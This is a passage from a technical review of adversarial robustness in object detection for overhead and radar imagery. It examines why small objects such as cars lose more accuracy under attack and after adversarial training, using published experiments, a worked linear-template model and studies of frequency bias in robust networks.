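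*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) tested adversarial training on synthetic-aperture radar images, which are built from reflected microwaves, although for classification instead of detection. Adversarial training with PGD at ε = 4 lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean images from 98.1% to 96.5% and raised its accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 86.5%.

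That is a far better trade-off than any detector has achieved, but the classifier's task was easier. It had to identify the target in an image of a single target, without finding it in a large scene or drawing a box around it. Adversarial training may also increase the computation needed to run the classifier, because it often requires wider or deeper networks, according to a different 2026 paper on radar target recognition that is also titled *ARMOR*.

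The radar study also tested an attack that inserts the signature of a few artificial reflectors into the image. Training against this attack lowered clean accuracy less than PGD training did, to 97.4%, but accuracy under PGD fell to 13.4%, compared with 41.9% for the normally trained classifier. The PGD-trained classifier could not resist the reflector attack. Training against one attack can therefore leave a classifier more vulnerable to another than normal training would.

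### Why cars and aircraft make a poor test of size

The only direct comparison between a small class and a larger one comes from UCAS-AOD. Li, Fang and colleagues, who describe vehicles as small objects, report that detectors under attack were less accurate on vehicles than on aircraft. In their example images, the attacked detectors also drew several overlapping boxes near the same car. These results seem to support the COCO pattern, but only weakly.

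A class can score lower under attack without having lost more of its accuracy. Suppose a detector scores 90 on aircraft and 70 on cars in clean images, and an attack cuts these scores to 18 and 14. Both classes have kept a fifth of their accuracy. Undefended detectors often score lower on cars than on aircraft even in clean images, so comparing the losses requires clean and attacked scores for each class, from both a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of the same detector.

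Even a larger drop in detection for cars than for aircraft would not show that size was the cause, because the two also differ in shape and surroundings. An aircraft seen from above has wings and a tail, and few other things at an airport look like it. A car looks like a small rectangle, as do skips, roof vents and many garden sheds. Aircraft usually stand well apart on plain concrete, while cars park in tight rows beside trees, shadows and buildings. Crowding alone could make a difference, because Pathak and colleagues found that detectors were less robust in images with more objects.

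Classes also differ in their number of training examples, which could help or hurt detection of small objects. Vehicles make up most of the objects in DOTA-v1.5, which should help a detector learn them. Li, Fang and colleagues worry that a small class may also be a rare one. DIOR's larger classes are more like places than objects, and a detector can recognise an airport, a golf course or a dam from its surroundings.

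Tests on military vehicles show how much classes can differ for reasons unrelated to size. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, attacked a YOLOv3 detector by adding the same perturbation to every image, with a budget of ε = 8. The detector had no adversarial training and had learned to find nine types of vehicle. A ground camera had filmed all nine from the side at the same set of distances.

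In visible light, the detector's clean mAP was 95 on a self-propelled gun but 7 on a tracked carrier towing a howitzer, even though the carrier and howitzer together made one of the largest targets. The attack cut the detector's accuracy by 55% on one armoured personnel carrier and by 96% on a pickup truck. The pickup was among the smallest vehicles, which fits a size effect, but van Lier and colleagues had built the perturbation on images of an SUV and an infantry fighting vehicle, and a pickup looks much more like an SUV than an armoured carrier does. The detector also lost more accuracy on the T-72, a main battle tank (78%), than on a much smaller scout car (68%).

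### The same vehicles from farther away

Comparing the same vehicles at different distances tests the effect of size better than comparing classes, because their shape and type stay the same. Van Lier and colleagues also built a perturbation from infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 m and applied it, again at ε = 8, to the same vehicles at other distances. The table gives the detector's mAP on daytime images, and the points lost are the difference between the two scores.

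| Distance (m) | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 | 9 | 77 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 81 | 5 | 76 | 94% |
| 2,500 | 69 | 15 | 54 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 84% |
| 3,500 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 84% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1 | 39 | 99% |
| 4,500 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

At 4,500 m, distance alone caused most of the drop in performance, since the clean score was only 10. The number of points lost to the attack fell steadily with distance, from 77 to 10, because the clean score was falling too. The share of the clean score lost shows no clear trend up to 3,500 m and then rises to almost all of it, but the 100% loss at 4,500 m was only 10 points on a detector that was already close to useless.

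The attack left very little accuracy at any distance, which makes differences between distances hard to see. The perturbation was also made from images at 1,500 m, and among the distances up to 3,500 m it did the most damage at 1,000 and 2,000 m, the two closest to 1,500 m. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how well the perturbation transferred between distances rather than how vulnerable the vehicles were at each distance. Haze and air turbulence also increase with distance, so the farthest vehicles were probably less distinct as well as smaller.

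Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, collected 6,284 drone images containing 90,886 vehicles, with the camera pointing almost straight down from 50, 70 or 90 m. They trained three detectors on half of the images, without adversarial training. On clean images, all three had an AP50 between 91 and 99 at every altitude. The researchers then pasted an adversarial patch onto the centre of each vehicle's roof, 50 pixels wide at 50 m, 40 at 70 m and 30 at 90 m.

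The patches generally worked best on vehicles that appeared largest in the image. Sun and colleagues' patch against Faster R-CNN removed 82% of the detector's accuracy at 50 m, 69% at 70 m and 47% at 90 m. For DETR, the loss fell from 47% at 50 m to 4% at 90 m. YOLOv8's losses were less regular, at 66%, 90% and 25%, but were also smallest at 90 m. Whole-image perturbations showed the opposite pattern on COCO, where they reduced accuracy more on small objects than on large ones.

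The patch did less damage at 90 m than at 50 m, and its smaller size does not explain the difference. If the camera's field of view stayed the same, a car at 90 m was about 56% as long in the image as at 50 m, while the patch was 60% as wide, so the patch covered slightly more of the car. Resizing may have weakened the patch, though, because Sun and colleagues shrank the 50-pixel version for the higher altitudes.

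They also tried smaller patches, so the results can be rearranged to compare altitudes for a patch of the same width. The table gives the AP50 of YOLOv8, the detector they built this patch against. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Patch width (pixels) | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| 10 | – | – | 98.4 |
| 20 | – | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| 30 | 84.2 | 39.9 | 74.5 |
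| 40 | 34.7 | 10.0 | – |
| 50 | 33.7 | – | – |

When the patch width was held constant, smaller vehicles were more vulnerable. With a 40-pixel patch, YOLOv8 scored 34.7 at 50 m and 10.0 at 70 m, and a 30-pixel patch did more damage at 70 and 90 m than at 50 m. The other two detectors also lost more to the 40-pixel patch at 70 m than at 50 m, and more to the 30-pixel patch at 90 m than at 50 m. Smaller vehicles therefore resist better when the patch shrinks with them, but worse when it stays the same size and covers more of the roof.

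None of these vehicles was small, at least in the original images. Sun and colleagues kept the patch under 40% of the average vehicle's area at each altitude. The 30-pixel patch used at 90 m covers 900 pixels, so the average vehicle at that altitude must cover more than 2,250, over twice COCO's limit for a small object. Buses make up nearly a quarter of the vehicles and raise that average, but a typical car at 90 m is still far larger than the roughly 90 pixels it would cover in a satellite image at 0.3 m.

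### Object size and perturbation budget

No published study appears to vary object size and perturbation budget (ε) together in overhead images, with or without adversarial training. Sun and colleagues varied altitude and patch width together, but patch width is not the same as ε.

Van Lier and colleagues came closest to showing whether whole-image perturbations reduce detection of distant vehicles sooner than near ones, although their cameras viewed the vehicles from the side. They varied the perturbation budget from ε = 4 to ε = 11 and the distance from 1,000 to 4,500 m, but in separate experiments. Across all the daytime infrared images, the detector's mAP fell from 59 without an attack to 39 at ε = 4, 16 at ε = 6 and 3 at ε = 8. They ran the distance experiment only at ε = 8, where the detector had almost no accuracy left to compare across distances. At ε = 4, it still had about two-thirds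 of its accuracy, which would have been enough for the comparison.

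## Why does the same perturbation budget cost a small object more?

The same perturbation budget harms detection of a small object more because the object's signal is already closer to the noise. If a small and a large object have the same contrast with the ground, an attack removes the same fraction of the signal from each. The remaining signal may still be strong enough to detect the large object but too weak to detect the small one.

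The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel, so an object of 900 pixels gives the attacker 25 times as many pixels to change as an object of 36. The larger object also has 25 times as many pixels that help a detector find it. These pixel counts alone therefore don't explain why a change of 8 brightness levels would harm detection of the smaller object more.

### Signal, attack and noise

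A linear template is the simplest detector that shows how this works. It lays a grid of weights, one per pixel, over each location in the image, multiplies each pixel's difference from the surrounding ground by its weight, and reports a target if the sum of the results passes a threshold. Real detectors are far more complicated, but many small changes add up in the same way.

Let μᵢ be the target's contrast at pixel i and wᵢ the template's weight there. On a clean image, the target contributes Σwᵢμᵢ to the sum on average. An attacker who wants to hide the target moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that lowers the sum, which removes ε for each unit of weight. The worst-case signal is therefore:

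$$S_{\text{attack}} = \sum_i w_i\mu_i - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If each of the target's n pixels has contrast c and weight 1, the signal is nc and the attacker can remove nε. The share removed is ε/c, which does not depend on n. With a contrast of 12 and a budget of 8, the attacker can remove two-thirds of the signal from a target of any size.

Noise grows more slowly. Suppose each pixel also varies randomly with standard deviation σ, because of the sensor or the texture of the ground. Random variations partly cancel when the template adds them up, so the noise in the sum is only σ√n. Dividing the signal by this noise gives the target's reserve, in noise units:

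$$\text{clean reserve} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{c}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{reserve under attack} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{c-\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

With a contrast of 12 and noise of 10, a 36-pixel target has a reserve of 7.2 noise units on clean images and 2.4 under attack. A 900-pixel target has a reserve of 36 on clean images and 12 under attack. A detector with a threshold of 3 noise units would usually miss the small target under attack and always find the large one.

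The square root depends on the pixels varying independently. Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to vary together, so n is better understood as the effective number of independent pixels, which is usually smaller than the number the target covers.

If the budget instead limits the total change to the image (the square root of the summed squares), the attacker can concentrate all of it on one target and lower its reserve by a fixed number of noise units, whatever its size. Small targets then do lose a much larger share of their reserve. The attack on the small runways in the LipSSD experiments used this kind of budget. A patch of fixed width likewise does more harm to a smaller vehicle.

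### Why a hardened detector ignores faint pixels

Adversarial training changes the weights. The best template against the attack is the one with the highest worst-case signal relative to its noise. A pixel whose contrast is below ε can only hurt, because the attacker can take away more than the pixel contributes, so its best weight is zero. Each remaining pixel should get a weight in proportion to what the attacker has to leave behind:

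$$w_i \propto \operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \epsilon,\; 0)$$

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that weights of this form are the best a linear classifier can use to separate two classes with Gaussian noise. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that the best robust classifier is the one that would be best on clean data if the classes had lower contrast. Adversarial training therefore produces a detector designed for fainter targets than those it usually has to detect.

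### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. The noise is 10, the budget is 8, and the detector reports a target when the template's sum exceeds 3 noise units, which happens at about one in 700 locations on empty ground. The small target has 4 strong pixels with a contrast of 12 and 32 weak ones with a contrast of 6. The large target has 25 times as many of each, so it covers 900 pixels, which is still small by COCO's definition.

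The ordinary template sets each weight equal to the contrast, which is the best choice for clean images. For the small target, the squared contrasts sum to 4 × 144 + 32 × 36 = 1,728, and dividing by the noise gives a reserve of 4.2. The attacker can remove 8 × (4 × 12 + 32 × 6) = 1,920, which is more than the signal.

The robust template gives the strong pixels a weight of 12 − 8 = 4 and the weak ones zero.

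| Template | Target | Clean reserve (noise units) | Found on clean images | Reserve under attack | Found under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | small | 4.2 | 88% | −0.5 | under 0.1% |
| Ordinary | large | 20.8 | 100% | −2.3 | under 0.1% |
| Robust | small | 2.4 | 27% | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Robust | large | 12.0 | 100% | 4.0 | 84% |

Both targets lose the same share of their clean reserve (42%) when the robust template replaces the ordinary one, but only the large target has enough reserve to absorb the loss. The robust template makes the large target detectable in 84% of attacked images and leaves the small one almost undetectable. This is an extreme version of the pattern in the COCO results, where small objects lost a larger share of their clean accuracy and gained less protection.

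Clean accuracy can also hide how small a reserve is. With the ordinary template, the detector finds 88% of the small targets and all of the large ones, so the two look similar, but the large target has five times the reserve. This may partly explain why the LARD runways were so easy to attack, even though an ordinary detector found them reliably on clean images.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's errors under attack into natural errors, which it makes even on clean images, and boundary errors, which appear only under attack. For the small target, the ordinary template has a natural error rate of 12% and a boundary error rate of 88%. With the robust template, the rates are 73% and 26%, so most of the boundary errors have become natural errors. For the large target, the robust template reduces the boundary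 error rate from 100% to 16% and adds no natural errors.

The example keeps the detection threshold fixed, but real detectors learn theirs, which could further reduce detection of small targets. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) analyses a similar mixture of strong and weak features, with one class more common than the other. There too, the robust classifier gives the weak features no weight. The best threshold for clean data also moves in favour of the common class, and moves further when the signal is weak.

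Most locations in an overhead image are empty ground. Suppose there are 1,000 empty locations for every target, and the detector sets its threshold to make as few errors as possible under attack. The best threshold is about 3.7 noise units for the large target and about 9 for the small one. The small target reaches only 2.4 even on a clean image, so the detector makes the fewest errors by never reporting small targets.

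These figures overstate the effect in real detectors. The COCO detectors lost 36–38% of their AP on small objects under adversarial training, whereas the small target in the example loses 69% of its detections. A network can adapt to each object, and real objects have a range of contrasts. The proof in *Provable tradeoffs* also doesn't cover nonlinear detectors in general, because it extends beyond linear classifiers only when a single feature carries all the signal.

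The example may also understate the difference between sizes, because it gives both targets the same proportion of weak pixels. Pixels at a target's edge mix its brightness with that of the ground, and a small target has proportionally more of them. When a car covers 15×6 pixels, 42% of them are on the edge. At twice the resolution, the same car covers 30×12 pixels, and 22% are on the edge.

### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

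The choice between the two templates is an example of a more general trade-off. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off exists in a simple two-class classification problem. One feature agrees with the correct class 95% of the time, and the attacker's budget is too small to reverse it. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

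An attacker with a budget of twice the weak features' average shift can make all of them point to the wrong class. A classifier that relies on them is nearly perfect on clean data but nearly always wrong under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this problem, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and any with 96% can have at most 76%.

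Tsipras and colleagues also showed that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to the second solution, because it gives the weak features zero weight. They then checked this on real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%.

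Object size does not appear in their problem, but the worked example shows how it matters. Dropping the weak pixels reduces clean accuracy only if there are too few strong pixels to identify the target on their own. The large target has 100 strong pixels, so it can do without the other 800, but the small target has only 4, which is too few.

The loss of accuracy also grows quickly with the budget. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained deep networks with different budgets on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and measured their clean accuracy.

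| Training budget (ε) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% | – |
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Each doubling of the budget roughly doubled the loss of clean accuracy. At ε = 8, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images reduced this loss, giving 84.7% clean accuracy instead of 79.6%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.6%.

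It is unclear how far the trade-off is inevitable for real images. In the two-class problem, it would remain even with unlimited training data, because it comes from the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, so a classifier that does both should be possible. This objection is weaker for tiny overhead targets, since human annotators miss many of them too. If only faint pixels distinguish a car from a shed, a detector that has to ignore them will confuse the two, however much data it learns from.

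With few training examples, adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy, since it acts as extra data and discourages the network from relying on accidental patterns. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits and much less with photographs, and the effect disappeared as the training set grew. Overhead datasets are often small, so a small loss of clean accuracy on one of them may not stay small with more data.

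### Does a larger input make a network easier to fool?

Other theoretical work seems to predict the opposite of the COCO results, since it finds that networks become more vulnerable as their inputs grow. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced this to how developers set a network's starting weights. To keep signal strength stable from layer to layer, they make each weight smaller as the number of inputs d grows, in proportion to 1/√d. An attacker can push all d inputs in the harmful direction at once, so the total effect grows as d/√d = √d.

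The worked example shows the same growth. With the ordinary template, the attacker can remove 4.6 noise units from the small target and 23.1 from the large one, five times as much for 25 times the pixels. But the target's signal grows at the same rate. A larger input hurts detection only when the extra pixels let the attacker change more without adding signal from the target.

Two experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues separate these cases. In one, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, roughly in line with √d. With strong adversarial training, vulnerability no longer depended on image size, as if the network had first shrunk each image back to its original size. In the other, they shrank real 256×256 photographs. Adversarial training gave a much better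 balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the originals than on the shrunken versions. The real detail helped the adversarially trained network, as expected from the template.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that, for any classifier, if the images of a class are spread widely enough through the space of possible images, almost all of them are either misclassified or close to an image that the classifier gets wrong. The proof relies on the fact that in spaces with many dimensions, most points in a region lie near its edge. The result is strong when the budget limits the total change to an image. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, the result guarantees almost nothing for large images, so it has little bearing on attacks with ε = 4 or 8.

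Shafahi and colleagues also argued that size itself is not the cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the fundamental limit on robustness stays the same when measured as change per pixel. Image content mattered more. Digits at 56×56 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs have almost the same number of input values (3,136 and 3,072), but classifiers for the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs.

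Later work has weakened the geometric explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how strongly real datasets show the concentration that the proofs need, and concluded that it could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. Each class occupied a tiny part of the space of possible images, which shrank faster than exponentially as the resolution rose. With their measurements, the formula from Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it predicts nothing.

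Larger images were still easier to attack when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the same pictures at four sizes. For the most robust classifier at each size, they measured the smallest distortion that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, this distortion, measured as mean squared error, fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated ones. For food images, the most robust classifier at every size was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the typical change per pixel needed to fool it fell from about 4.5 brightness levels to 1.9. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks.

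These results are hard to reconcile with the better balance that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on full-size photographs. The two teams measured different things, since one looked at accuracy and vulnerability together and the other looked only at images the classifier got right. But both varied the size of the whole image. When a small car and a large building appear in the same image, the detector's input dimension is the same for both. If the number of pixels on an object had the effect that image size had in these experiments, large objects would be more vulnerable than small ones, and on COCO they were not.

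### The ground around a small target

The template covers only the target's own pixels, but a detector also uses the surroundings, which the attacker can change too. Winter and colleagues describe earlier work in which patches placed outside an object's box fooled detectors, and a defence that trains the detector to rely less on context.

When a target is small, its surroundings make up a larger share of the detector's input. An 8-pixel margin around a 6×6-pixel target contains 448 pixels, more than 12 times as many as the target. The same margin around a 30×30-pixel target contains 1,216 pixels, about a third more than the target.

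Giving even a small weight to pixels in the margin around a target can help the attacker. Suppose the ordinary template gives each margin pixel a weight of 0.5, a twelfth of the weight of a weak target pixel, and the margin carries no information about whether a target is present. The attacker's push then rises by 93% on the small target and by 10% on the large one. If the margin is informative, as a road is for a car, the detector gains some signal, but the attacker can still alter the margin.

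The attacker can also create false targets on empty ground. In the worked example, an attack with ε = 8 can raise bare ground by 8 levels and lower a strong target pixel from 12 to 4, so the attacked ground looks more like a target than the target does. A template can resist both kinds of attack only where the contrast is more than twice the budget, or above 16 here. The mechanism explains why small targets are easier to hide, but it does not make them easier to fake. With the robust templates and a threshold of 3, the attacked ground would set off the large template almost everywhere and the small one at about 8% of locations.

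### Where budgets of 4 and 8 come from

Li and colleagues used ε = 4 on COCO because it is the common setting for attacks on ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one main object that fills much of the frame, and a classifier only has to name it. Using the same budget for detection assumes that a change that leaves such a photograph recognisable is also reasonable for an object of a few dozen pixels.

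Researchers have long chosen budgets to suit the images. For their main experiments, Tsipras and colleagues used about 77 brightness levels for handwritten digits, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for ImageNet photographs. Digits can remain recognizable after a large change because they are white strokes on black, with a contrast of up to 255. The effect of a budget on a target likewise depends on the target's contrast, and a grey car on a grey road may have very little. In satellite images, contrast also depends on how the operator converts the sensor's raw values to the 0–255 scale, so the same budget can be mild in one archive and severe in another.

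In the worked example, halving the budget to ε = 4 lets the robust template use the weak pixels again, at a quarter of the weight of the strong ones. The template finds the small target in 82% of clean images instead of 27%. The protection is still poor, because under an attack of the same strength the robust template finds 15% of small targets and the ordinary template finds 12%. The large target is detectable in every case at this budget, attacked or not. These results support scaling the training budget to object size, although a detector trained at ε = 4 has no guarantee against an attack at ε = 8.

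Published budgets are not always comparable. Winter and colleagues found that some attacks strictly limit the total change in the final image to ε, while another limits only the change at each step. A third attack, run with ε = 5, changed pixels by up to 7. They also doubt that the largest change to any pixel is a good measure of how noticeable a perturbation is to people. At the same ε, a faint regular pattern may stand out on smooth tarmac or water but disappear in a forest.

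### Attacks on enlarged images

Developers often enlarge an image before detection so that small objects cover more cells of the feature map. Li and colleagues did this on COCO, and their training algorithm adds the perturbation to the batch of images that enters the network, which suggests that the attacker acted after the enlargement. In that case, each original pixel of a 640×480 photograph corresponds to about 2.8 pixels that the attacker can change separately, so the perturbation can be finer than any detail the camera recorded.

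Enlargement does not necessarily help the attacker. If it turns each pixel into a 2×2 block of copies and the template weights all four equally, the signal, the noise and the attacker's push all grow fourfold, so the target's reserve is unchanged. But the template could give the four copies weights of 3, −1, 3 and −1. These add up to 4, so the template responds to the target as before, but their absolute values add up to 8, so the attacker can do twice as much damage as with equal weights.

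Ordinary training does not penalise such weights, because they do no harm on clean images. This is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks became more vulnerable when the images were enlarged. Adversarial training does penalise these weights, and in that experiment it removed the added vulnerability. The extra freedom should therefore matter less for adversarially trained detectors than for ordinary ones, though neither experiment on copied pixels tested object detection.

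An attacker who alters an archived image before the detector enlarges it can change only the original pixels. Robustness figures measured by perturbing the enlarged image may therefore understate robustness to this attacker. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricts perturbations of 224×224-pixel images to a subset of the possible directions and varies the size of that subset. A similar experiment on a detector could allow only the perturbations that changes to the original pixels can produce, and compare the damage to small objects with that of an unrestricted attack at the same ε.

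## Does adversarial training blur away the detail that small objects depend on?

Adversarial training probably blurs away some of the detail that small objects depend on. Adversarially trained image classifiers rely more on coarse structure and less on fine detail than normally trained ones, and blurring removes much more of a small object's contrast than of a large object's. No published study appears to have tested both effects in one adversarially trained detector. The claim that lost detail causes the drop in accuracy on small objects is therefore an inference, for everyday photographs as well as overhead images.

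### Coarse and fine patterns

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles a pattern completes per pixel. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, in which light and dark pixels alternate, has a frequency of 0.5. The Fourier transform splits any image into such patterns, so researchers can delete some frequencies and rebuild the image from the rest. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse patterns and leaves a blurred image. A high-pass filter keeps the fine ones and leaves mostly edges and texture.

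The coarsest pattern that completes a full cycle across a 16-pixel object has a frequency of 1/16 cycle per pixel. For a 160-pixel object, it is 1/160. If a network stops using all patterns that repeat in less than 8 pixels, the small object has only the range from 1/16 to 1/8 left, which is one doubling of frequency, while the large object still has more than four doublings.

### Networks tested on filtered images

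Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. They compared normal training, adversarial training, and normal training that was deliberately cut short so that clean accuracy was close to that of the adversarially trained networks. They filtered the test photographs with the low-pass and high-pass filters and with one that deletes frequencies at random, then measured each network's accuracy on the photographs it had classified correctly before filtering.

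| Network | Coarse patterns only | Fine patterns only | Random frequencies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Normal training, undertrained | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

Removing the fine patterns barely affected the adversarially trained network, but removing the coarse ones made it almost useless. Low clean accuracy alone does not produce this result, because the undertrained network did not respond this way.

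Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 photographs, one at a time and at equal strength, and measured the error rate for each. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the coarsest patterns, the adversarially trained network had more than twice the error rate of the normally trained one.

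This weakness also affects ordinary images. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, and also lowered it on images with artificial fog. Haze affects overhead images in much the same way. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on an overhead detector, but it would be worth doing before deploying an adversarially trained one.

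Other studies reached similar conclusions with different methods. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, deleted each frequency in turn and recorded how much the network's output changed. In adversarially trained networks, low frequencies had most of the effect. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine patterns of another, then checked which photograph the network recognised. All the robust CIFAR-10 models they examined, including seven trained for adversarial robustness, favoured the photograph that supplied the coarse patterns more than ordinary models did. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, restored the frequencies gradually, starting with the lowest. The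 normally trained classifier kept improving as finer patterns returned, whereas the adversarially trained one soon stopped improving.

The most useful numbers for judging small objects come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They adversarially trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, then deleted the finest three-quarters of the frequency components from the test images, which removes most patterns that repeat in less than 4 pixels. Clean accuracy fell from 76.67% to 74.18%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 43.12% to 46.12%. The fine patterns therefore added little to the network's accuracy on clean images and reduced it on attacked ones.

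### Smoother filters

Adversarial training also changes the network's weights. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A smooth filter, in which neighbouring weights are similar, averages out fine patterns. Huang and colleagues found smoother filters in the first layer of their adversarially trained network. In that layer's output, the ratio of the constant part to the varying part rose to 6.36 during training, compared with 2.03 in the normally trained network.

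Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, measured filter roughness as total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, both older architectures, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. Li, Chen and Hu's COCO detectors all used ResNet-50, so smoother filters may not explain their losses on small objects.

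A network without smoother filters can still lose fine detail in its later layers. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, measured the fine patterns in the output of every layer of a ResNet-18 and found fewer of them overall after adversarial training. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, showed striped patches of different frequencies to ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most. The adversarially trained versions still had many units tuned to high frequencies, though fewer than the standard versions.

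### Shape and texture

Adversarially trained classifiers also rely more on shape than on texture. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 67% matched the shape for adversarially trained classifiers, compared with about 25% for normally trained ones. Cutting photographs into tiles and shuffling them, which destroys shape but preserves most texture, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 58% with normal training and 34% with adversarial training. On plain silhouettes, the adversarially trained model was more accurate, at 22% compared with 4%.

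Reliance on shape may not help a network detect small objects in overhead imagery, even though a car seen from above is mostly outline. In the classifier experiments, the photographed objects usually fill much of a frame 224 pixels wide, so an outline is a coarse pattern and fur or skin is a fine one. The outline of a 15-pixel car falls in the same frequency range as the texture of a much larger animal, so a network that ignores fine patterns will lose the car's shape along with the animal's texture. This argument extends the classifier results to an object size that the experiments did not test.

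### How much contrast a blur removes

A simple model shows how strongly the effect of smoothing depends on size. Treat the object as a round blob whose brightness fades from the centre along a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation s, and blur it with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation b. The result is another Gaussian with variance s² + b². Blurring spreads the same total brightness over a larger area, so the peak falls by the ratio of the areas:

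$$\frac{\text{peak contrast after blurring}}{\text{peak contrast before}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+b^2}$$

With b = 2 pixels, a blob with s = 2 keeps half its peak contrast and one with s = 20 keeps 99%. A blob looks about four standard deviations wide, so these two are roughly 8 and 80 pixels across.

A car's length and width each contribute a factor of s/√(s² + b²). The table uses a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide and sets s to a quarter of each dimension. The weaker blur, b = 0.75, halves the strength of patterns that repeat every 4 pixels, which is about the cutoff Huang and colleagues used.

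| Car size in the image | Contrast kept, b = 0.75 | Contrast kept, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 3.6 pixels (0.5 m per pixel) | 73% | 31% |
| 15 × 6 pixels (0.3 m per pixel) | 88% | 53% |
| 30 × 12 pixels (0.15 m per pixel) | 97% | 80% |

Nobody has measured which value of b matches an adversarially trained detector, and the value makes a large difference. At b = 0.75, a car in a 0.3 m satellite image loses only 12% of its contrast. That looks too small to explain why small objects lose more than a third of their AP on COCO. But AP does not fall in proportion to contrast, and the true blur could be stronger, because Huang and colleagues' network may also have ignored patterns coarser than their cutoff.

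Blurring lowers an object's contrast but can still make it easier to find, because it also averages out noise. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, the best filter for finding a blob is a blur of the blob's own width. A blur with b = 2 halves the contrast of a blob with s = 2 but makes it easier to detect against such noise.

Blurring does more harm when the background varies slowly, as it does across shadows or patchy fields, because the blur fades the target but leaves that variation almost intact. It can also merge neighbouring objects. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, two cars parked 0.6 m apart have a gap of only two pixels, which a blur with b = 2 would nearly erase.

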